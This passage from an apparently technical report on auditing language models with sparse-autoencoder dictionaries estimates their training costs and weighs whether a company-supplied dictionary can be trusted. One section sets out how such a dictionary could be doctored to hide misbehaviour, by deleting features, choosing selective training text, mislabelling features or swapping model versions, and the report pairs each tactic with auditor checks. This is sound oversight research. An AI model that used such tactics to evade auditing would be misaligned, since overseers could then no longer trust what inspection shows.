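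Only the developer can remove this barrier. For a model with a hidden size of 5,120, the activations at one layer take up about 10 kilobytes per token, so eight billion tokens would take up 82 terabytes. A developer is unlikely to send out that much data about a secret model. It could more plausibly run the auditor's training code on its own computers and keep the finished dictionary there.

### What Google's suites took

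Anyone can collect activations from an open-weight model, so the obstacles to training dictionaries for one are computing power, storage and engineering. Google DeepMind's two suites of dictionaries give some idea of how large these obstacles are.

Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute; a fifth is about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the suite at about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it describes, which gives nearly the same number. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. In its announcement of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

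The engineering was difficult because dictionaries are small networks that train quickly, so their training data must be read from disk quickly too. On eight of Google's older chips, a dictionary with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations, a rate of eight billion in about a day. To train a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte per second. They were training several dictionaries on the same layer at once, so they built shared servers that read each batch from disk once and sent it to every dictionary.

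### An estimate for a 27-billion-parameter model

*Qwen-Scope* describes a realistic example, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and a hidden size of 5,120. Each of its dictionaries has 81,920 features. Qwen has already published these dictionaries, but an auditor might need to inspect a model of the same size that has none.

For each token of training text, the number of operations is roughly

$$C \approx 2N + 6L\,(2dw)$$

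where $N$ is the model's number of parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the hidden size and $w$ the width. The first term is the cost of running the model, which takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The second is the cost of training the dictionaries. Each has about $2dw$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, and training takes about six operations for each one: two to compute the output and four to work out the adjustment.

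For this model, the formula gives 376 billion operations per token: 54 billion to run the model and 322 billion to train the dictionaries. Training takes most of the operations because the 64 dictionaries have 54 billion parameters in total, twice as many as the model. A billion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

Researchers usually rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, by the hour. Nvidia's H100, a common type, has a nominal peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, but real training is slower. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8 per cent of their own chips' peak. At a more cautious 40 per cent, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training on a billion tokens would take about 260 GPU-hours.

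Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimated its market price at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. At these rates, a billion tokens would cost between $770 and $1,200, and the eight billion used for most Gemma Scope dictionaries would cost between $6,200 and $9,400.

These prices could change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and on-demand GPUs of every type sold out. An auditor with a deadline might not find any to rent, but auditors who can wait could pay much less, because Nebius rents out spare H100s from $0.79 an hour if it can take them back. Training a dictionary can tolerate such interruptions, since the job can save its progress and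 resume later.

The formula also comes close to the actual amount of computation used to train Gemma Scope. It gives about 6 × 10²² operations when applied to the widths and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, with five dictionaries for each combination of location and width. Repeating that computation on rented H100s would cost between $130,000 and $200,000.

### Storing activations or computing them again

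Saving the activations would cost more than the training. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens produce

$$64 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 \times 10^9 \approx 6.55 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 655 terabytes. At Nebius' standard rate for object storage, keeping them would cost about $9,000 a month. Running the model on the same text again would take only about 38 GPU-hours, or $170 at the on-demand price.

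An outside group should usually compute activations as it needs them instead of storing them, because at Nebius' rates storage would cost about $310,000 a month for 20 pebibytes and about $1.5 million a month for 110 petabytes. Lieberum and colleagues at Google concluded the opposite. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once, and they expected this to hold in general. However, Google presumably pays much less for its own disks than a cloud customer does.

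This saves disk space but needs more memory, because the model and the dictionaries must be loaded at the same time. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself and the records used to adjust it. The 64 dictionaries would then need about 860 gigabytes, while a server with eight H100s has 640. The group could train the dictionaries for half the layers, then run the text through the model again to train the rest. For eight billion tokens, the second run would add at most $1,350.

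### From a basic set to a full suite

Google DeepMind trained several dictionaries at each location so that researchers could compare them, which accounts for much of the cost of a large suite. The table applies the formula to a basic set and to suites of this kind, assuming that activations have the same length at all three locations in a layer. The larger model is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384. Its dictionaries have 262,144 features each, which keeps the ratio of dictionary width to hidden size the same.

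| Model | Dictionaries | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | One per layer | 1 billion | 260 | 770–1,200 |
| 27B | One per layer | 8 billion | 2,100 | 6,200–9,400 |
| 27B | Five at each of three locations per layer | 8 billion | 27,000 | 80,000–122,000 |
| 27B | The same, plus a second set four times as wide | 8 billion | 135,000 | 400,000–610,000 |
| 405B | One per layer | 8 billion | 41,000 | 120,000–183,000 |
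| 405B | Five at each of three locations per layer | 8 billion | 546,000 | 1.6–2.5 million |

The estimates for the larger model are probably too low for dictionaries of equal quality. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model needs a wider dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, and a wider dictionary needs more text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens required grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so doubling the width would require about 1.6 times as many tokens and about three times as much compute.

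All of these figures are for training that works the first time. An inexperienced team would also pay for failed runs and for testing different settings. Its engineers' salaries would probably cost more than the computing for a basic set.

### Dictionaries that span layers

The table leaves out cross-layer transcoders, which are the best tool for tracing chains of cause and effect. They cost more because each feature needs a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one. With 64 layers, that makes

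$$\frac{64 \times 65}{2} = 2{,}080$$

decoder matrices instead of 64. At 81,920 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for the 27-billion-parameter model would have about 900 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, training would need 14 terabytes of memory, or about 180 H100s just to hold it.

McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they split the decoders across many chips. They started training from features in their finished single-layer dictionaries instead of random values, choosing from the earliest layers first and leaving out later features too similar to those already chosen. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. An outside group would probably also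 have to limit cross-layer transcoders to small models, or use ordinary transcoders for each layer and accept longer chains.

### The cost of finding every feature

Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for Gemma 3 27B, takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training one dictionary per layer takes about 3 × 10²¹, or 0.13 per cent of that. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2024 that finding all the features in every layer of a model would take much more computing than training the model, which at first seems inconsistent with these estimates.

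But the Anthropic researchers meant a complete set, and they thought that even their dictionary of 34 million features was probably orders of magnitude too small. OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, which Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, gives a way to check this. Training one like it for each of the 64 layers would take

$$6 \times 64 \times (2 \times 5{,}120 \times 1.6 \times 10^7) \times 4 \times 10^{10} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24}$$

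operations, slightly more than training the model. If a complete set needed ten times as many features, the cost would rise at least tenfold. Software that skips inactive features would reduce the total, but the statement still looks right for anything close to a complete set.

No one knows how many features a complete set would have, so no one could confirm they had found them all. Auditors who train their own dictionary must accept, as the labs do, that it will miss some. A dictionary trained with less compute will miss more, usually starting with the rare features.

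### Labelling the features

Labeling the features would add little to the total cost. Paulo and colleagues reported a cost of $200 per million features. At that rate, labeling the 5.2 million features in the basic set would cost about $1,050. Labeling the 79 million in the suite with five dictionaries at each location would cost about $16,000, although many would be near-duplicates that a group could skip.

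This covers only the cost of writing the labels. Testing them thoroughly can cost much more, especially checking whether a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. Gao and colleagues found this check extremely expensive with GPT-4, so they used a much cheaper method that describes features as patterns of tokens. An auditor could label every feature and test only the few dozen labels that matter to the audit.

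Labeling rare features takes more text. Collecting 40 examples of a feature that fires once in every 10 million tokens takes about 400 million tokens. Running the 27-billion-parameter model and all 64 encoders on that much text would take about 30 GPU-hours, or $135. At that price, an auditor who trains a dictionary has little reason to settle for labels based on 10 million tokens.

### Cheaper methods

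Auditors can save money by training dictionaries for fewer layers. A single dictionary halfway through the 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $800 for eight billion tokens at the on-demand price. Most of that pays for running the first half of the model, so adding a few more layers is cheap. Dictionaries at the four depths that McDougall and colleagues chose for their crosscoders, from 25 to 85 per cent of the way through, would cost about $1,650 in total. The labs, too, have sometimes settled for a few layers of a large model. But auditors risk choosing layers where the fault is hard to see.

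An auditor could also adapt an existing dictionary. McDougall and colleagues adapted their base-model dictionaries to the Gemma chat models, using users' prompts from two public datasets and answers generated by the chat models. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most features carry over, and starting from them made training faster and more stable. If a billion tokens of conversation were enough, adapting a full set for the 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,200, plus the cost of generating the answers. An auditor could do the same for a version that another company has fine-tuned. But this method works only if somebody has published the base model's dictionary, which makes publishing it more valuable.

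Neighbouring layers could also share a dictionary, because the residual stream changes gradually and nearby layers should have many directions in common. If four layers shared one dictionary, each token would supply four activations to train on, and two billion tokens would provide as many examples as eight billion did before. The cost for the whole model would fall from $9,400 to about $2,350. The examples would be less varied, though, because four activations from the same token resemble one another. Lamsiyah and colleagues list sharing dictionaries and transferring them between layers among several ways to change the cost of training, but caution that researchers still need to establish what structure survives. Sharing is especially risky for an auditor looking for a fault that develops between two layers, because the dictionary treats those layers alike.

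### Who can afford what

A university group with its own server of eight H100s could train the basic set for the 27-billion-parameter model in about 11 days. The suite with five dictionaries at each location would take nearly five months, and adding the wider set would bring the total to almost two years. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B wouldn't fit on the server, because its parameters alone would take up 810 gigabytes.

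Many groups have fewer resources than this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most recent interpretability papers still used weak models, which suggests that even running a good one is often too hard. But the Fudan group trained 256 dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and individual researchers have published sets for newer models. University auditors can therefore usually train dictionaries for small models, or for a few layers of a medium-sized one. They usually cannot afford full suites for medium-sized models, or nearly anything for the largest.

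Government institutes have far more money. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the task force that became the AI Security Institute, and the most expensive suite in the table would cost about 2 per cent of that. Britain's national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, whose GPUs are similar to the H100. If the whole machine were free, it could do the computing for that suite in just over four days. Even a dictionary of 16 million features for every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, at about 1.7 million GPU-hours, would take roughly two weeks. Storage would be harder to arrange, and other researchers need the machine too, but an institute could realistically train a basic set for any open-weight model it considered important.

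An institute is more likely to lack time than money. The investigators in the UK institute's sandbagging game didn't train dictionaries because it would have taken too long. Evaluators who get less than a week with a new model might want a dictionary within two days. Training one that quickly for the 27-billion-parameter model would require about 44 H100s running without interruption, software that already works, and people who know how to use it. The evaluators would then still have to label the features and begin the audit.

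A published dictionary would save such an institute several days at the start of an audit. It could save a university group studying a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B more than $100,000, and the group would probably have no dictionary otherwise.

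## Whether a dictionary made by the audited company can be trusted

Auditors who can't train their own dictionary, or don't have time to, must use one from the company they are auditing. A feature that fires on suspicious prompts is more trustworthy evidence than the absence of one, because an auditor with enough access can suppress the feature and see whether the model behaves differently. When no feature fires, the auditor has nothing to test, and the dictionary may have missed something.

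A dictionary can mislead auditors by accident or by design. Nobody has publicly caught a lab doctoring one, but dictionaries made in good faith have so many flaws that auditors might not notice a doctored one.

### Measures of fidelity

Developers usually report two measures of how faithfully a dictionary reproduces activations. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary:

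$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. The second measure is the rise in the model's loss, meaning how much worse it predicts text, when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs. McDougall and colleagues report both measures, but note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

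Both measures are averages, so a dictionary can score well on them and still miss the information an auditor needs. Suppose again that the third number in a toy activation is 0.2 when the user means harm and −0.2 otherwise. The first two numbers have a combined variance of 25, and the dictionary reproduces them exactly but always drops the third. The third number's variance is 0.04, so the FVU is 0.04/25.04, or 0.0016. An auditor could not tell from this dictionary whether the user means harm, even though it explains 99.8 per cent of the variation.

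### Features that a dictionary misses

Nobody has a full list of a real model's features, so nobody can count how many a dictionary misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by creating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, with the correct width and number of active features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the TopK autoencoder recovered only 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

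They then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, to compare ordinary dictionaries with constrained ones whose features stayed at or near random starting values. The constrained dictionaries did about as well. Their labels scored 0.87 for predicting when a feature fires, against 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries. On a test of changing one fact without changing others, the constrained dictionaries scored 0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary ones.

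This comparison is a little generous to the handicapped dictionaries, because it takes the best type for each test. The type that did best at editing facts also had some freedom to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction), so training could determine up to 36 per cent of its squared length. But when the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which leaves about 10 per cent, the editing score fell only to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Even so, a company's good scores on standard tests don't show that its dictionary found the model's real features.

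Using a poor dictionary more carefully doesn't help much. In controlled tests, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, but recovery hardly improved because the main problem was the learned directions.

### Features that don't fire when they should

A dictionary can contain the right feature and still mislead an auditor about when the model uses it. In a wide dictionary, a broad feature such as "mathematics" may split into narrower ones for algebra and geometry. Or the broad feature may remain but not activate on algebra, because the algebra feature already activates there and training penalises activating both. Researchers call this absorption. If the model were processing algebra, an auditor watching only the mathematics feature would wrongly conclude that it wasn't processing mathematics.

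Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, and had a language model write ten similar texts for each feature. Of 1,347 features with clear labels, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, so poor imitations don't explain most of the failures.

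Only about 6 per cent of the clearly labelled features did this badly. But the test had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the features sampled, including the rare ones, so it is weak evidence about features for rare behaviour. Wider dictionaries also did worse on average, which is a drawback for auditors who want a wide dictionary because it misses fewer features.

### Do different dictionaries find the same features?

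Two honest training runs can produce quite different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. When the dictionaries had 131,000 features each and were trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features appeared in both. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a method identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary, apart from trivial differences such as feature order.

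Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that wider dictionaries recover more of these, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained dictionaries at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 on two models. About 70 per cent of the features at width 4,096 had a close match in every wider dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features.

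The theory also suggests that splitting may be temporary. At width 512, one feature fired on nearly all the tested words beginning with "a". At 2,048, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on many of those words instead. At 131,072, the general feature was back alongside the narrow ones. The drop in the general feature's coverage disappeared when the researchers let more features be active at once in the smaller dictionaries.

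Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the results may not hold for the residual stream of a chatbot. Their mathematical guarantee also covers only common features. It says that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature is active on a given text, $T(m)$ is the sum of these probabilities for every feature outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. If the probabilities fall with the square of a feature's rank, making the dictionary four times as wide only doubles the number of features the guarantee covers. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the guarantee promises.

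The theory gives auditors more reason than the sanity checks do to trust common features. But both suggest that dictionaries find common features first, which is a problem if an auditor is looking for behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

A feature's absence from the dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks the corresponding behaviour. The model may represent the behaviour at another layer, in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, or across several features with unhelpful labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the training data or the encoder may also explain why a feature is missing. If a company truthfully announced that its dictionary contains no feature for deception, the public would learn almost nothing about whether the model deceives.

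### What happens when the model changes

A dictionary describes the model that supplied its training activations, and companies often train their models further. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined an extreme case by training two small models for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous version. They also trained comparison models on the same amount of real text. The original dictionary matched Pythia-160M less well with each round. For Gemma 2 2B, the mismatch varied by layer and was greatest in the late layers.

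Training the dictionary a little further on each new version of the model mostly restored its reconstructions. But in Pythia, individual features remained less useful for recognising a topic, even when the full set of features still contained the information. To see how this can happen, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the first number represents some concept. A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives strengths of 3 and 4, so its first feature tracks the concept. A dictionary with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives strengths of 5 and 0. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but with the second, an auditor has to combine two features to recover the concept.

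Ordinary updates are probably gentler than five rounds of training on a model's own output. The most common case is a dictionary trained on a base model and used on its chat version, and this often works fairly well:

- He and colleagues found no significant loss of quality on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, except at the last layer. With one dictionary from the middle of the model, the rise in loss was 0.162 for the base version and only 0.090 for the chat version.
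- *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write its text from left to right. Base dictionaries worked on the chat version at every layer except the deepest.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that the answer depends on the model and on how its developer fine-tuned it.

Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base model raised the loss of a Gemma 2 chat model only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model did, though the base dictionaries did worse on unexplained variance. They suspect that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. The loss result is therefore less reassuring for an audit than for research, because a base dictionary could miss those features and still pass the loss test. *Overcoming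 Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many behaviours of interest first appear during fine-tuning. It uses crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both versions of a model and show which features changed, but an auditor would need activations from both versions to train a crosscoder.

### How a company could mislead on purpose

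The simplest trick would be to delete embarrassing features. Deletion alone raises the reconstruction error, but a company could hide this by training the remaining features a little further. Suppose the company deletes the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the earlier toy dictionary and lowers the thresholds of the others. The activation (3, 4, 0.2) now sets off "bridges" at strength 3 and "San Francisco" at strength 4. The error is still 0.2, so an auditor who checks the reconstruction finds nothing wrong.

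A company may also delete harmful features for good reasons, as Goodfire did with its Llama dictionaries, but auditors still lose access to those features. A company that filters a public release should at least publish how many live features it removed and what subjects they covered, and give approved auditors the full version.

A company could also hide misbehaviour through its choice of training text for the dictionary, which would be harder to detect than deleting features. If it used encyclopaedia articles and left out conversations in which the model misbehaves, the dictionary might not contain a feature for the misbehaviour. The company wouldn't have to alter any files, and could say that it had used a standard public dataset.

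False labels would be easier to catch than vague ones. If a company labelled a feature for deceiving users "polite disagreement", anyone able to run new text through the dictionary could see when the feature fires. A vague label would be less likely to look deliberate, because automatic labelling often produces vague labels anyway.

Finally, a company could supply a dictionary for an earlier or safer version of the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows how hard this might be to notice. It applied Google's published dictionaries to Gemma models after setting some of their weights to zero. With half the weights of Gemma 3 1B zeroed, the variance left unexplained by the dictionary rose from 0.011 to 0.024 under one pruning method and to 0.077 under a harsher one. For a Gemma 2 model with 30 per cent zeroed, it rose from 0.267 to 0.283 under the gentler method. The intact Gemma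 2 model already scores far worse than either pruned version of Gemma 3, and almost the same as its own pruned version, so an auditor who saw only the 0.283 would have no reason to suspect a mismatch.

### Checks that an auditor can make

| Check | Access it needs | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure reconstruction on the auditor's own prompts | Activations and the dictionary, or error sizes from the lab; measuring the rise in loss also requires changing activations as the model runs | Crude deletions, a stale dictionary, the wrong version |
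| Test labels on new text | Feature strengths for prompts the auditor writes | False labels, absorbed features |
| Train a small dictionary and compare | The supplied feature directions, plus the model's weights or permission to run training code on the lab's servers | Missing common features |
| Plant a fault and look for it | Permission to fine-tune a copy of the model and see its features | Blindness to one kind of fault |
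| Require training details and file fingerprints | Documents and hashes from the lab | Selective training text, files swapped during the audit |
| Confirm which model produced the activations | The weights, or a secure enclave and the public service | The wrong version |

An auditor should measure reconstruction separately on prompts about the subjects of concern, such as weapons. Suppose a company deleted a feature that fires on one token in a million. Even if the dictionary then failed completely on those tokens, the overall FVU would rise by only about 0.000001. A much larger error on weapons prompts than on similar harmless prompts would be far more informative than the overall FVU. It wouldn't prove that the company deleted anything, because dictionaries with nothing deleted also reconstruct text unlike their training data poorly. The company should also state the FVU it measured on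 the correct model and the text it used, so that the auditor can repeat the measurement.

An auditor can test a label by writing some texts that fit it and some that almost fit. Tian and colleagues' method works without labels, so it can show that a feature is unreliable even if the company described it badly. For features that promote particular words, the auditor can use Liu and Deng's method of reading meanings from the weights. This method doesn't depend on the company's example texts, but it requires the model's output matrix.

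Training a small dictionary for comparison takes little compute if the model is also small. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours on one GPU. The auditor then has to match its features with the company's. EleutherAI, a research group, uses a standard algorithm that pairs the features of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. The pairs tend to be either close matches or unrelated features.

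If the results of Peng and colleagues hold for chatbots, about 70 per cent of the features in an auditor's dictionary of width 4,096 should have a match in a wider, untampered dictionary trained on the same text. The auditor should expect fewer matches if the text is different. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence of tampering, especially since untampered dictionaries differ so much between training runs. The auditor would do better to train several small dictionaries from different starting values and look for any feature that appears in all of them but not in the company's.

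An auditor can test the dictionary more directly by planting a fault. The auditor chooses a fault, trains it into a copy of the model, and asks colleagues who don't know what it is to find it with the dictionary. If they repeatedly find faults of one kind, then finding no such fault in the real model is some evidence that it has none. If they fail, as the AI investigator mostly did with dictionary features in AuditBench, the auditor knows not to rely on the dictionary but can't tell whether the company tampered with it. The extra training may also have left the dictionary slightly out of date for the copy.

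Published training details would let an auditor look for suspicious choices and try to repeat the training. McDougall and colleagues set a good example by publishing their learning rate, batch size and number of training steps for several stages, and by naming their sources of chat prompts. But the base dictionaries were trained on text from the same sources as Gemma 3's training data, which Google hasn't released, so outsiders can't reproduce them exactly. An auditor of a closed model could ask to inspect the dictionary's training text on the company's premises. The company should also give the auditor a hash of the dictionary file before it learns what the auditor is looking for, so that it can't remove the relevant features afterwards without the auditor being able to tell.

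With an open-weight model, auditors can compute the activations themselves and only have to confirm that the product they are auditing uses the same weights. With a closed model, they would again need a secure enclave and a comparison with the public service. For that comparison, the lab should return both the features and the model's answer from the same run. The prompts should include some that different versions of the model are likely to answer differently, because two versions can give the same answer to an easy question.
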